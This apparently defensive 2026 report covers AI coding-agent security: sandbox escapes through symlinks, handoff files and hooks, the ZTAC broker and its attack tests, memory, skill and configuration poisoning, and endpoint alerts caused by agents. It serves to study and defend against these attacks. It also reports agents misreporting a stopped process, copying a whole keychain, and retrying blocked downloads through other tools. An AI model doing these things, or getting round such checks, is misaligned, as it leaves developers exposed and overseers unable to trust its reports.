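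A virtual machine contains an agent's processes, but not the changes the agent makes to files in a folder shared directly with the host. Docker's *Isolation layers*, the documentation for a product that runs each agent in its own microVM, warns that when the user shares a working folder this way, the agent's changes appear on the laptop as soon as it writes them. The editor on the laptop then opens the changed files outside the virtual machine.

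In July 2026, Cohen and colleagues, writing for the security company Pillar, disclosed seven ways to bypass the limits on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity editor. They sorted these into four kinds of failure: sandboxes that allow anything not explicitly forbidden, project settings that act as code, command lists that approve a command by its name without checking its arguments, and privileged background services that the agent can reach. Cursor and OpenAI patched the flaws specific to their products, OpenAI also paid a bounty, and Pillar lists a fix for the one flaw that Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI shared. Google judged the two Antigravity findings difficult to exploit and lowered their severity. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

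### The name that a check approves

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many of these escapes to a single cause. A check approves a name, such as a file path or a command, and a later step resolves that name to an object, the particular file or behaviour that takes effect. The escape happens when that object differs from the harmless one the check assumed.

Commey finds this gap in five places. A path may be a symbolic link, which points to another file, so an innocent name can lead to a password file. An approved command may have options that make it write files or start other programs. A repository may contain configuration that Git executes. An approval may remain valid after the thing the person approved has changed. The fifth place is handoff files, which create the gap because different tools classify the same folder differently. A sandbox rule may protect a folder with a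 particular name, while Git and some editors recognise a repository or a virtual environment by the files inside it, whatever the folder's name.

Misleading names have been a problem for operating systems for decades. Agents make it worse because hostile text can lead an agent to create such names itself.

Commey's remedy is to identify the object a request refers to, make the decision about that object, and check that it is still the same one when it is used. The prototype, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs on macOS and is built on the assumption that the attacker already controls the agent completely.

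The agent runs in a kernel sandbox called a cell. From there it can load its own code, read its own key and connect to one other program, the broker. It can't open the project's files, use the network or start a process by itself, so it sends the broker a signed request for each of these. The broker checks the signature, works out which file, program or network address the request refers to, and applies the policy to that target. The policy may allow the request, refuse it or hold it for a person. The broker carries out permitted requests and keeps a signed log.

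The default policy has 26 rules about files. The agent needs approval to read or write likely credentials, and to write files that other tools will run or follow later, such as shell scripts, editor tasks and agent settings. It is not allowed to write directly to the folder where Git keeps its records. Elsewhere in the project, the rules protect the files that make a folder a repository or virtual environment, so renaming the folder doesn't evade them.

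A program that the broker starts for the agent could break these rules once it is running, so ZTAC also enforces them with a kernel sandbox around each program. The sandbox blocks any action that the broker would hold for review, because a running program has no way to get a person's approval.

### What 74 attacks showed

Commey scripted 74 attacks and checked whether each achieved its goal, for example by testing whether a planted secret had reached a server. All 74 succeeded against an agent with no protection. Commey then tested a tool allowlist, both alone and with a command sandbox modelled on those in commercial agents. Programs in the sandbox could read the whole disk but write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and they had no network access. An attack counts as "held" if it ended with a request waiting for a reviewer who did nothing.

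| Kind of attack | Number | Allowlist lost | Allowlist and sandbox lost | ZTAC lost | ZTAC held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Running programs | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Handoff files | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Forged or repeated requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
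| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The two attacks that beat ZTAC sent a secret key to an approved destination, once in encoded form and once in two halves. The broker searches outgoing requests for recognisable secrets, but it did not detect the key in either case.

The totals somewhat overstate ZTAC's advantage. In the last three kinds of attack, the attacker forges requests, misuses approvals or acts from inside a harness they have taken over. The simpler systems failed to stop all 21 of these attacks, largely because they had no relevant defence. A prompt injection usually controls what the model requests but not the harness's code, so many real attackers could not attempt all of them. ZTAC still did much better on the other 53 attacks, failing to stop 2, while the allowlist failed to stop 45 and the allowlist with a sandbox failed to stop 35.

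Adding the command sandbox stopped none of the eight handoffs, because the agent could still write any file in the workspace and the planted file took effect later, outside the sandbox. ZTAC held five of them for review because the agent had asked the broker to write the file. In the other three, the agent used a script to try to write the file, and the kernel blocked it.

Commey then removed parts of ZTAC one at a time to find out which mattered. The five handoffs that ZTAC had held for approval all succeeded without the approval step, and the other three succeeded without the file rules in the sandbox around each program. So the protection against handoffs came from a list of dangerous files and, in most cases, a person who had not approved the request.

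These eight attacks involve only four kinds of file: look-alike repositories, a virtual environment, editor tasks and an agent hook, which is a command that an agent product runs automatically at a set moment. For the repositories and the virtual environment, Commey ran the relevant tool afterwards to see whether the planted code started. For the editor tasks and the hook, which make up five of the eight attacks, Commey checked only that the file was in place. ZTAC's rules cover all four kinds, so the experiment tests how well the rules work when an attack is disguised, but not when it uses a kind of file the rules don't list.

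Commey also re-created the mechanisms of ten incidents that researchers had disclosed in 2025 and 2026, without running the affected products. The allowlist stopped none of the ten, and the allowlist with a sandbox stopped four. ZTAC let none through, though it left three for a reviewer to decide.

ZTAC's protections also block some legitimate work. It completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, such as editing a file or running a test, and 4 of 7 longer workflows, while both simpler systems completed everything. Programs inside ZTAC can't start other programs, and the agent can't create a virtual environment. Build tools routinely start other programs, so ZTAC would probably fail more often on a typical large project. The delay is a smaller problem. A request to the broker takes about 4 milliseconds, and a short Python run took 26 milliseconds instead of 8.

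Commey worked alone, designed both the defence and the attacks, and tested them on one small Python project with scripted requests instead of a working agent. The sandbox used for comparison only approximated real products, which protect some workspace files that it left open and so might have stopped some of the eight handoffs. Commey's account of ZTAC's flaws may be the most useful evidence in the paper. While writing the attacks and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws, seven of which were the kind of gap between a name and an object that ZTAC is meant to close. Commey fixed all eight, but reports that he kept finding new disguises as he extended the set of attacks.

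### Approvals bound to the actual file

ZTAC relies heavily on a person's decision, so it matters what that person sees and what the approval covers. *GhostApproval*, published in July 2026 by the cloud security company Wiz, showed that a coding assistant's confirmation dialog could name one file while the assistant changed another. The dialog displayed the name of a file in the project, which was a symbolic link to a file in the user's home folder. According to Commey, six assistants had this flaw.

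ZTAC displays the file behind the link. It also binds each approval to the agent that asked, the exact request and the actual file, and the approval expires after ten minutes or a single use. An early version bound approvals only to the request, and Commey found that an approval stayed valid after the name referred to a different file. A related flaw let the agent add another file to a Git commit, which is a recorded set of changes, after a reviewer had approved it. ZTAC now stores the state of the repository with the approval and rejects the commit if that state has changed. Commey does not claim the same guarantee for operations such as merging two lines of work, because the stored state omits some of what they depend on.

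Approving exactly the right command may not cover everything the command causes. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gave Claude Code permission for one specific commit in a project where a hook added other changed files to every commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included an edit the user had not meant to include. Wang planted the hook, so the figure does not show how often this happens in practice, but no attacker was involved and the model did nothing unusual. Wang also designed a cryptographic token that binds an approval to details such as the tool, its arguments and the session. The token made no significant difference here because none of those details had changed.

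This is the handoff problem in reverse. A file in the project changes what an approved command does. ZTAC avoids this by disabling Git hooks for the agent, which also disables any useful checks the project runs through them.

### Why no list of dangerous files is complete

A list of protected files is limited by what its writers knew about other people's tools. Commey concedes that if a tool runs a file that the rules do not name, ZTAC does not cover it until somebody adds a rule. A developer might install an editor extension that introduces a new kind of executable file, and the maker of the sandbox would have no control over that. Cohen and colleagues described a different list, meant to block dangerous features of macOS, as "a list of things somebody remembered to block", and the description also fits a list of protected files.

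Vendors don't agree on which files to protect. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* names three protected folders in a Codex workspace, one for Git's records and two for agent configuration. It does not list editor tasks. Anthropic has a beta wrapper that runs all of Claude Code in a sandbox. At the top level of a project, the wrapper protects Git hooks, shell start-up files, several kinds of agent configuration and, unless the user opts out, Git's own configuration. Commey's rules also cover editor settings and automated workflows.

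On macOS, Anthropic's wrapper applies its rules whenever a program writes a file. On Linux, it lists the protected files once, at launch, so the list doesn't include repositories that the agent creates or downloads during the session. Anthropic advises users to review anything the session created.

A longer list would catch more, but each entry also interrupts legitimate work. Commey's simulated reviewer received 8 approval requests across the 46 operations and approved them all. Real users who face that many requests may stop reading them.

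Some files can't usefully go on the list. Suppose the developer asks the agent to repair a failing test. The agent has to edit the test, which the developer will then run. A test is a program, so a hostile line in it runs with the developer's authority. A legitimate edit and a hostile one would both change the same file at the developer's request, and the same tool would run both. They differ only in their contents, which a rule about paths does not examine. The same is true of a build script, and Commey accepts that only a review of the change can judge either. A second model could do part of that review, but hostile text could mislead it too.

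### Three remedies

Protected paths are the easiest remedy, and they need no attention once set up. They suit files that an agent rarely needs to change, such as Git hooks. NVIDIA's ban on changing configuration files, even inside the workspace, is a strict version. On the laptop, a rule covering the editor's task files would prevent the simplest form of outcome (b), but the attacker could try an unlisted file or put the same code in a test.

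Another remedy is to hold the agent's files back until somebody has reviewed them. Docker has a mode in which the agent can read the developer's repository but works on a private copy inside the virtual machine. The agent's changes reach the laptop only when the developer fetches them. Fetching transfers commits, and Git hooks aren't part of commits, so a planted hook stays in the virtual machine. The agent can still read everything in the original folder, including password files that the developer has told Git to ignore.

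If the developer shares the folder directly, Docker recommends treating the changed files like a pull request, or proposed change, from an untrusted contributor. It warns that hooks do not appear in Git's usual display of changes. A developer could therefore read every line Git displays and still miss a dangerous hook.

Zhong and colleagues built a Linux file system, YoloFS, that avoids this blind spot. It holds back all of an agent's file changes, inside and outside the project, and lists them for the user. The agent can't accept its own changes, and the editor on the laptop keeps working with the old files until the user accepts them. YoloFS also shows the agent what each command did so it can undo mistakes. Agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task, and YoloFS held them for the user to judge.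 On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and interrupted the user less.

A hijacked agent has no reason to undo what the attacker wanted, so the 8 self-corrections are weak evidence for outcome (b). The relevant defence in that case is the user's final review. Zhong and colleagues showed that YoloFS preserves the user's chance to reject a harmful change, but a user might still miss one among dozens of routine edits.

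People can also review an agent's changes before the build system runs them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that the company treats Copilot's coding agent as an outside contributor. Because automated workflows may have access to secrets, they do not run on the agent's changes until a person approves. In March 2026, GitHub gave administrators an option to skip this approval, since waiting for it slows the agent's work. Separately, when a project requires approvals before it accepts a change, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work, so somebody else must approve it. Neither rule protects a developer who downloads the agent's changes and runs the tests on a laptop before anyone has approved them.

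The remaining option is to run the developer's own tools inside the isolation too. In a development container, the editor connects to a container that holds the project and runs the agent, the tests and the build tools. If a planted file takes effect, it can reach only what the container can reach. This is the broadest of the three remedies because it covers files that nobody listed and tests the agent has edited.

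It also requires the most from the developer, who has to do all the work inside the container, because opening the folder even once in an ordinary editor brings the danger back. Anything valuable inside the container also remains exposed. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs in a development container with its own sandbox switched off, a malicious project can steal whatever is there, including Codex's credentials, and recommends this setup only for trusted repositories. Most code eventually leaves the container to run on a server or a customer's machine, so somebody still has to review it.

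Better records could support all three remedies. Cohen and colleagues want products to record whether a file came from the user, the repository or an agent. The editor lacked that information when it opened the planted file. With it, the editor could prompt the user before running the file. Pillar sells software that keeps such records, so it has a commercial interest in the idea. The records would be hard to interpret when both a person and an agent had edited a file, or when a build had turned the agent's source code into a new program.

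For most developers, the existing evidence favours protecting the few files an agent rarely needs to change, running the agent's tests and builds in an isolated environment, and reviewing anything before it leaves that environment. But nobody has compared these remedies directly. Commey measured attacks by a scripted adversary, while Zhong and colleagues measured side effects that an honest agent might notice.

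A fair comparison would test each remedy on the same agents and the same large projects. One team would write the lists of protected files, and another would plant files without seeing the lists. The researchers would then use real editors, Git and build tools, and count how often the planted code ran. If the lists stopped nearly all of these attempts, their gaps would matter less in practice.

The experiment would also need working developers to review agents' edits to tests and build scripts without knowing which few were hostile. If they missed many of the hostile edits, there would be a strong case for moving the developer's tools inside the isolated environment, even if that were considerably less convenient. The experiment should run for several weeks so that the researchers could also count how many developers had turned off each remedy.

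## What remains after the agent is stopped: schedulers, start-up entries, configuration and memory

A hijacked agent can plant an editor task that runs when the developer opens the folder. It can also leave changes that take effect without anyone opening a file. For example, it can register a program that the operating system starts at every login, or edit the text and settings that its own harness loads, so that the next session is compromised from the start.

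Scheduled jobs, start-up entries and background services are forms of operating-system persistence, and they keep working after someone deletes the agent. Standing instructions, saved memory, tool settings and installed skills are forms of agent-state persistence. They do nothing until an agent loads them, but they can be hard to distinguish from files the user wants to keep.

Stopping an agent can be difficult because a background task may keep running after the agent reports stopping it. *Ring-0 by Default*, by Li, Huang and colleagues, tested whether three coding agents could stop a background task. Claude Code reported success in all five runs, but the process kept running. Codex stopped its task, and Gemini CLI had no tool for stopping one. A responder should therefore check the operating system's list of processes rather than rely on the agent's.

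### Start-up entries and background services

In outcome (c) on the developer's laptop, the agent adds a start-up entry. On macOS and Linux, this is usually a small file in a folder that the operating system reads at login. That folder is outside the project, so the limit on writing covers it. But the kernel must enforce that limit, because shell commands bypass the harness's path checks.

Even then, a program may be able to create a job by having a background service outside the sandbox write the file. Cohen and colleagues found four kinds of failure in coding agents' sandboxes, one of which was privileged services within the agent's reach. The sandbox has to limit which services the agent's programs can contact, as well as which files they can change.

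Defenders have long dealt with these methods. MITRE ATT&CK lists Scheduled Task/Job, Boot or Logon Autostart Execution, and Create or Modify System Process among its persistence techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the notes for the October release, list the creation of scheduled jobs and services among the data that defenders can collect. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE-run research group, reproduces ATT&CK's advice to monitor the places where Linux and macOS keep scheduled jobs and to look for jobs created by unusual users. Looking for unusual users works poorly against a coding agent, because the agent runs under the developer's own account.

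Elastic, which sells endpoint security software, described a case of this kind from July 2026, though there may have been no attacker. On a developer's Mac, shells running under Claude Code logged in to a web application and collected spending and other figures. The session also opened a tunnel, which gave a program on the laptop a public internet address without changing the firewall. It installed background services that macOS would keep running after the session ended, including one that checked whether the public address still worked. Sessions in this period ran with an option that let the agent act without asking for approval.

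An intruder might leave these traces, but Elastic did not confirm any malware. It concluded that somebody might simply have been managing a private dashboard with the agent's help. The tunnels used well-known free services that developers also use for testing.

The services could expose a local application to the internet regardless of who wanted them, and ending the session or uninstalling Claude Code would not remove them. If the developer says they did not want the services, somebody has to remove each one and change the passwords that the session sent through the tunnel.

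### Three ways to change what an agent loads

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the July release of the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has three entries that cover most agent-state persistence.

Context poisoning means manipulating the text an agent's model works from so that the agent's behaviour changes persistently. An attacker may get the agent to save a hostile note in its memory, which carries over to later conversations, or plant an instruction in a single conversation that continues over several sessions. If the agent is in a shared channel, one person's hostile message can affect how it deals with everyone else there.

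An attacker can change an agent's configuration by editing its system prompt, knowledge sources, tool settings or security controls. MITRE points out that such a change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration.

Tool poisoning means that a tool the agent trusts does something materially different from what it appears to do. The hostile part can be in the description the model reads, the tool's code or its output. A tool that works as it appears to but fetches a hostile web page does not count. MITRE suggests that a package that only delivers conventional malware is better described as a malicious package.

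MITRE grades the evidence for each technique using levels defined in its *Updates* (2025). A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a security exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

| ATLAS entry | What the attacker changes | Evidence level | Closest ATT&CK persistence entry |
|---|---|---|---|
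| AI Agent Context Poisoning (AML.T0080) | The agent's memory or a continuing conversation | Demonstrated | None close |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration (AML.T0081) | Standing instructions, settings and tool connections | Demonstrated | Office Application Startup |
| AI Agent Tool Poisoning (AML.T0110) | A tool's description, code or replies | Realized | Compromise Host Software Binary |

The comparisons with ATT&CK are approximate. MITRE links the persistence categories of the two catalogues but names no ATT&CK counterpart for any of these three techniques. In Office Application Startup, an attacker changes something that a genuine Office program loads when it opens, such as a template. A harness loads its settings in a similar way. In Compromise Host Software Binary, the attacker alters a program already installed.

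MITRE rates poisoned tools as "realized" because of attacks that put the hostile part in the tool's code. It rates hostile tool descriptions as "demonstrated" and hostile tool replies as only "feasible". One example of harmful code is an email tool that sends the requested message and secretly copies it to the attacker. Such a tool works even if the model would refuse every hostile instruction, so the best-documented form of agent-state persistence is also the closest to ordinary malware. Memory poisoning may be more common than its rating suggests, because a victim could easily mistake a hostile note for a legitimate one written by the agent.

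Defenders also have less to search for. In MITRE's catalogue of defences, the pages for *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, *Modify AI Agent Configuration* and *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* list no files, processes or other artifacts to examine.

### Settings, notes and saved conversations

Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether agents can change what they will load later. With approvals switched off, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each wrote to its own settings file in all five runs. Gemini CLI also did so in a mode that automatically approves only file edits. The researchers did not check whether the new settings then took effect.

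In all three products, when an agent wrote a note to its memory file, the harness included the text in the model's input at the next session. A note in the user's general memory file appeared in every project. A hostile note would therefore reach the model, though the model might not obey it. Because the model would see the note again in every session, even a small chance of obeying it would add up. If a model followed a note in 1% of sessions, independently of one another, the chance that it would do so at least once in 100 sessions would be about 63%.

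Deleting the memory file left a copy of the note in the saved session transcript. Text that agents had fetched from outside also stayed in the transcripts in all 15 runs. These copies are harmless until somebody resumes the conversation and the harness sends the transcript to the model again.

None of the three products checked whether anyone had altered the transcript. When Li, Huang and colleagues added a forged entry in the right format, each product presented it to the model as a message from the user in all eight runs. An attacker could therefore make a hostile instruction appear to come from the user. The researchers do not consider this an exploit, because it requires write access to the user's files. But a hijacked agent may already have that access, and with approvals off, Claude Code and Codex could rewrite their own transcripts. However, resuming a session did not restore its permissive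 approval mode.

Stopping outcome (d), in which the agent changes its own standing instructions, would require some layer to distinguish a hostile edit from ordinary upkeep. The kernel can identify the file and the program that wrote to it, but in Elastic's case that was not enough to tell the two apart. Two days before the tunnel activity, a general-purpose utility, not Claude Code itself, wrote to Claude's project memory. That could have been tampering or the agent updating its notes through the shell.

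The harness may also have a record of what the agent had read before it wrote the note. FIDES, the design that attaches trust labels to data, suggests a way to use that record. The harness could mark a note as untrusted if the agent had read untrusted text before writing it, then block consequential actions based on that note in later sessions. But a coding agent reads so much outside text that nearly all its notes might be marked untrusted.

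### Skills that outlast their removal

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a common format for adding abilities to agents. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. At the start of each session, the harness adds the name and description of every installed skill to the model's standing instructions. A hostile description can therefore influence the agent even if nobody uses the skill.

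Their analysis divides persistence into two forms. A malicious skill can write hostile text into the files that hold the agent's standing instructions or memory. It can also change the agent's configuration, for example to approve dangerous operations in advance. Both changes affect sessions that do not use the skill, so uninstalling it does not undo them.

The threat model for OpenClaw, a personal assistant, lists three persistence threats: malicious skills, poisoned skill updates, and tampering with the agent's configuration. All three persist in the agent's own state. An assistant that can run programs on the user's machine may also be able to create a start-up entry in the operating system, which an administrator working only from that list would miss.

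Removing a skill from a marketplace does not remove the installed copies. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a malicious skill that collected keys and tokens from developers' machines and was installed more than 1.7 million times in July 2026. The hosting platforms took it down within twelve hours of hearing about it. Copies survived in other repositories, on sites that had mirrored the listing and on users' machines, because the format has no way to revoke an installed skill.

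An administrator could record each skill's contents at approval and check for later changes. This would catch many attacks, but not one that researchers at Air Security demonstrated in June 2026. Their skill contained nothing malicious and passed every scanner applied to it. It directed the agent to a web page that the researchers controlled, where they put hostile instructions after the review. They gained control of more than 26,000 agents without changing the skill's files.

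### Project settings that took effect before the user agreed

An agent can also load settings that a stranger wrote. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three such flaws in Claude Code to Anthropic. In each, a project's code ran before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the most direct case, a developer would download a repository to review a proposed change, and Claude Code would start up and run a command from a hook in the repository's settings.

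Li, Wu and colleagues describe similar flaws in Claude Code that the security company Check Point disclosed in February 2026. One, CVE-2025-59536, let a repository run commands at start-up or approve its own tool servers. The other, CVE-2026-21852, let a repository redirect the agent's traffic, including the user's authentication tokens, to an attacker's server. Anthropic fixed the first in version 1.0.111 and the second in version 2.0.65. Updating prevents further leaks, but an attacker can keep using an already leaked token until somebody revokes it.

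Anthropic advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet. Its own fix for the three flaws, which makes Claude Code wait for the user's agreement, protects a developer inspecting someone else's repository but does much less against outcome (d). If a hijacked agent alters the settings of a project that the developer accepted months ago, the developer has already agreed to trust it, so the altered settings take effect at the next start. To prevent that, Claude Code would have to ask again whenever the settings changed.

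### What each response removes

A responder who knows only that an agent was compromised has several options. Each removes some of what the agent may have left:

| Response | What it removes | What it may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the session | The active conversation and most programs running under it | Detached programs, start-up entries, and everything the agent will load next time |
| Uninstalling the agent | The agent's program files | Start-up entries, and often settings, memory and skills that another agent could load |
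| Clearing the agent's memory | Saved notes | Transcripts, standing instructions, settings, skills and start-up entries |
| Deleting the virtual machine | Everything on its own disk, including start-up entries inside it | Shared folders, and anything that runs on the laptop itself |
| Erasing the disk and reinstalling the system | Both kinds of persistence on the laptop | Online repositories and accounts, and anything hostile in a backup |

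None of these steps makes a stolen password or key useless. The owner has to replace those separately.

Deleting a virtual machine does not remove any agent state stored outside it. In Claude Cowork, for example, the user's workspace and Claude's configuration folder are both on the laptop. Deleting the virtual machine would remove a start-up entry that the agent had created inside it, but a hostile instruction in either folder would remain, and the agent could load it again in a new virtual machine.

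Reinstalling the system has a similar weakness. If the agent saved altered instructions to the project's shared repository, the developer will download them again along with the code. Colleagues who use the same repository may have them too.

A more selective clean-up would remove unknown start-up entries, restore the agent's instructions, settings and skills from a copy made before the compromise, and delete the notes and transcripts written since. This is much less disruptive than reinstalling everything, but the responder has to know when the compromise began and have a clean copy. Project files usually have a history in Git, but memory often has none, and Li, Huang and colleagues found that the agents they studied keep no earlier versions of their notes.

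### Agents that run on a schedule

A scheduled agent combines the two kinds of persistence. A scheduler starts the agent at a set time, and the agent then loads its instructions and notes. If the developer created the scheduled job and it starts the vendor's genuine program, an investigator who examines only the job will find nothing wrong, because the hostile instructions are in the text the agent loads. Anthropic lists the folders where scheduled agents keep their state among the places where an injection can persist and take effect again at every start.

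The clean-up also depends on which scheduler starts the agent. If the operating system's scheduler starts it, the job appears in the usual list of scheduled tasks. A harness may keep its own schedule, which a search of start-up entries would miss. In tests by Li, Huang and colleagues, a scheduled task in Claude Code was still present after they resumed the session, although it did not run in the non-interactive mode they were using. If the schedule is on the vendor's servers, even reinstalling the laptop's operating system will not cancel it.

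A scheduled program can restore a hostile note that the user has deleted, and an agent that reads the note can recreate a scheduled job that the user has removed. A responder should therefore suspend every schedule first, then clean up both kinds of persistence, and only then let the agent run again.

Approval prompts give little protection when an agent runs on a schedule, because nobody is there to answer them. Either the agent waits for an answer, which defeats the purpose of scheduling it, or the user has approved its actions in advance. Li, Huang and colleagues recommend that a harness ask the user to confirm any schedules it restores when a session resumes. That would give the user a chance to notice a job they never wanted.

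### Preventing a change or finding it later

Operating-system persistence is the easier kind to prevent. Coding agents seldom need to create start-up entries, so a kernel sandbox or virtual machine can stop them from doing so with little inconvenience to the user. If the agent runs without such isolation, a responder can still search a fairly short list of places afterwards. The search takes some judgement, as Elastic's case shows, because a service the developer wanted may look like one an intruder left.

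Preventing changes to an agent's state has a bigger drawback, because people want agents to remember things. Li, Wu and colleagues propose making configuration files read-only during normal work, which the kernel can enforce, and requiring the user to confirm any change. They also recommend using checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, to detect unauthorised changes to configuration and memory. They argue that no legitimate skill needs to change the agent's core memory without the user knowing. That may be true, but agents also routinely update their own memory, and each update changes the checksum. Checksums therefore suit settings and standing instructions better than memory.

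The harness can also check agent state files when it loads them. An agent may be able to avoid a check on writing by using the shell, but the altered file does not affect the agent until a harness loads it, so a check at that point covers every way of making the change. The harness could compare settings, instructions and skills with the versions the user last approved, and ask about any differences before starting the session. The record of approved versions would have to be stored where the agent could not write, which again requires the kernel or a separate machine. Any other agent that loaded the same files would need its own check.

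This comparison would not help much with memory, which is supposed to change between sessions. Anthropic expects classifiers will increasingly have to examine what an agent loads at start-up. Those classifiers could stop some malicious notes, but an attacker could reword a note until it got through, as attackers did with PIGuard in Ma and colleagues' tests.

The harness could also save dated copies of the memory outside the agent's reach. Once somebody discovered a compromise, the user could restore a copy from before it began, although a hostile note could still take effect before then. The user would lose anything useful the agent had learned since that copy was saved, but for most people that would be better than reading hundreds of notes and guessing which ones an attacker had written.

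## Whether endpoint security tools can recognise a compromised agent

An agent's memory can be restored, or a start-up entry deleted, only after someone notices that something is wrong. On a company laptop, endpoint detection and response (EDR) software usually does the detecting. It can detect intruders because they do things that ordinary users rarely do, but coding agents do many of the same things while helping their users.

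A behavioural rule describes an action or short series of actions that security researchers have seen in attacks. For example, a rule might describe a script decrypting the passwords saved in a browser. When a program's behaviour matches the rule, the software can block the action, alert an analyst, or silently record it for other rules to use later.

A match with a detection rule is strong evidence of an intruder only if intruders take the matched action much more often than honest users do. Suppose that one laptop in 100,000 has an intruder on a given day, that half of intruders decrypt browser passwords, and that honest activity does so on one day in a million. The odds that a match comes from an intruder are then five to one. If developers install agents that decrypt browser passwords on one day in twenty, the odds fall to one to 10,000, although neither the rule nor the intruders have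 changed. These numbers are invented, but the problem appears in endpoint data from 2026.

### A week of alarms on Windows

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines seven days of rule matches from June 2026 caused by AI agents and the programs they started on Windows. The analysis counts machines instead of events, so an agent that repeats a blocked action a hundred times counts the same as one that tries it once.

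Among rules that block, credential access (attempts to reach stored passwords and keys) made up 56.2% of the matches and execution (running programs in ways that attackers favour) made up 28.8%. Among silent rules, evasion (behaviour that could hide an attack) made up 38.5% and command and control 34.0%. Sophos attributes this to agents making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands that resemble attackers' commands.

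One rule, which detects programs decrypting credentials stored by a browser, accounted for 42.6% of the blocked credential access. In Sophos's example, Claude Code triggered the rule while automating a browser with GStack, a popular set of add-on skills. Sophos considers this activity almost certainly benign but still thinks blocking it was right.

In another case, Codex tried to download a legitimate installer from the official Python website. It used a Windows utility that attackers also use for downloads, and the security software blocked it. Over the next ten minutes, the agent tried several variations, then switched to a second utility, which a different rule blocked. Sophos points out that changing tools after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely.

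The software also stopped Cursor from placing a script in the Windows start-up folder, which is outcome (c) on the developer's laptop. The file's name suggested it was connected with an ordinary application, but Sophos did not have the script's contents, so it could not confirm the script's purpose. The block was still useful because a coding agent rarely needs a start-up entry.

Sophos calls the data a first pass and draws no firm conclusions from it. The Hacker News notes that the data covers only one vendor's customers. The percentages are reported without the number of machines involved or the number of agents that triggered nothing, so they cannot show how likely an uncompromised agent is to trigger an alarm. They also depend partly on which rules Sophos has set to block and which to run silently.

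### Fifty-nine alerts in a thousand

Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, estimates how many such alarms deserve attention, using data from customers of Intezer, a company that sells automated investigation of security alerts. About 73,000 of 16.9 million alerts, or 0.43%, related to AI. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. Fishbein also mentions 18-fold growth over six months, but the 685% figure is safer because it covers the period when reporting was stable across regions.

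CrowdStrike (2026) reports a similar trend but describes it inconsistently. According to one summary of its threat-hunting report, agents produce 2.5 times as many leads as manual activity. In another, CrowdStrike says leads from agents are growing 2.5 times as fast, which could be true even if agents still produced only a small share of the total.

Fishbein classifies 94.1% of the AI-related alerts as noise, 5.8% as security risks and 0.02% as real attacks. Noise means legitimate activity that set off a detection written before AI agents existed. A security risk is an exposure without a confirmed compromise, such as an agent running with its permission checks off. In one case, an agent copied every password in a Mac's keychain to a temporary file because it needed one token.

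Of every 1,000 AI-related alerts, 941 are noise and about 59 matter. Nearly all of the 59 are exposures, since only one alert in 5,000 is a real attack. If a team tuned its rules to remove nine-tenths of the noise and nothing else, the 1,000 alerts would shrink to about 153, of which 39% would matter. That would greatly help anyone looking for unsafe use, but someone looking for attacks would still have to examine about 760 alerts to find one.

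Attacks were rare among alerts before agents became common. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security teams in which only 0.01% of alerts were associated with true attacks. Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds* reports that CrowdStrike's threat hunters start with more than 14 million leads a day and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, an even lower ratio of roughly one per 142,000 leads. Several leads can belong to the same incident, but the company clearly has to discard almost all leads.

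The attacks that Fishbein confirmed were phishing that used the names of well-known AI companies as bait, and none came from an organisation's own agent. Hijacked agents may be rare, or they may be hard to tell from uncompromised ones, because an injected instruction that led to plausible development work could easily end up in the 94.1%. Nobody planted known hijackings among the alerts to find out how many the analysts would catch.

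Fishbein lists agents running without permission checks as both the main security risk and the largest source of false positives. The line between noise and risk is therefore unclear, and the figure of 59 is approximate.

Severity ratings do little to help analysts choose which alerts to investigate. A single detection at one customer, triggered by a developer's agent setting up a shell, produced 55% of the alerts that Intezer's system rated critical. The genuine installer for Anthropic's desktop application set off ransomware warnings at several companies. Intezer's system closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and sent 5.4% to a human analyst. Automatic closing is hard to avoid at this volume, but it would help a hijacked agent go unnoticed if it resembled an uncompromised one.

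### Two vendors, two diagnoses

Sophos concludes that its existing rules work as designed. It would adjust some to allow for known agents but leave others unchanged, because some actions, such as decrypting browser passwords, are risky whoever does them. The Hacker News suggests that a team could relax rules about downloads and oddly formatted commands when the program belongs to a known agent, works in the agent's usual folder or downloads from a reputable source. The rules on stored credentials would stay strict.

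The first two exemptions have a serious weakness because they also apply to a hijacked agent, which runs as the same program in the same folder as an uncompromised one. Checking the reputation of the download source is safer, since the attacker must then find a reputable site that will host the file.

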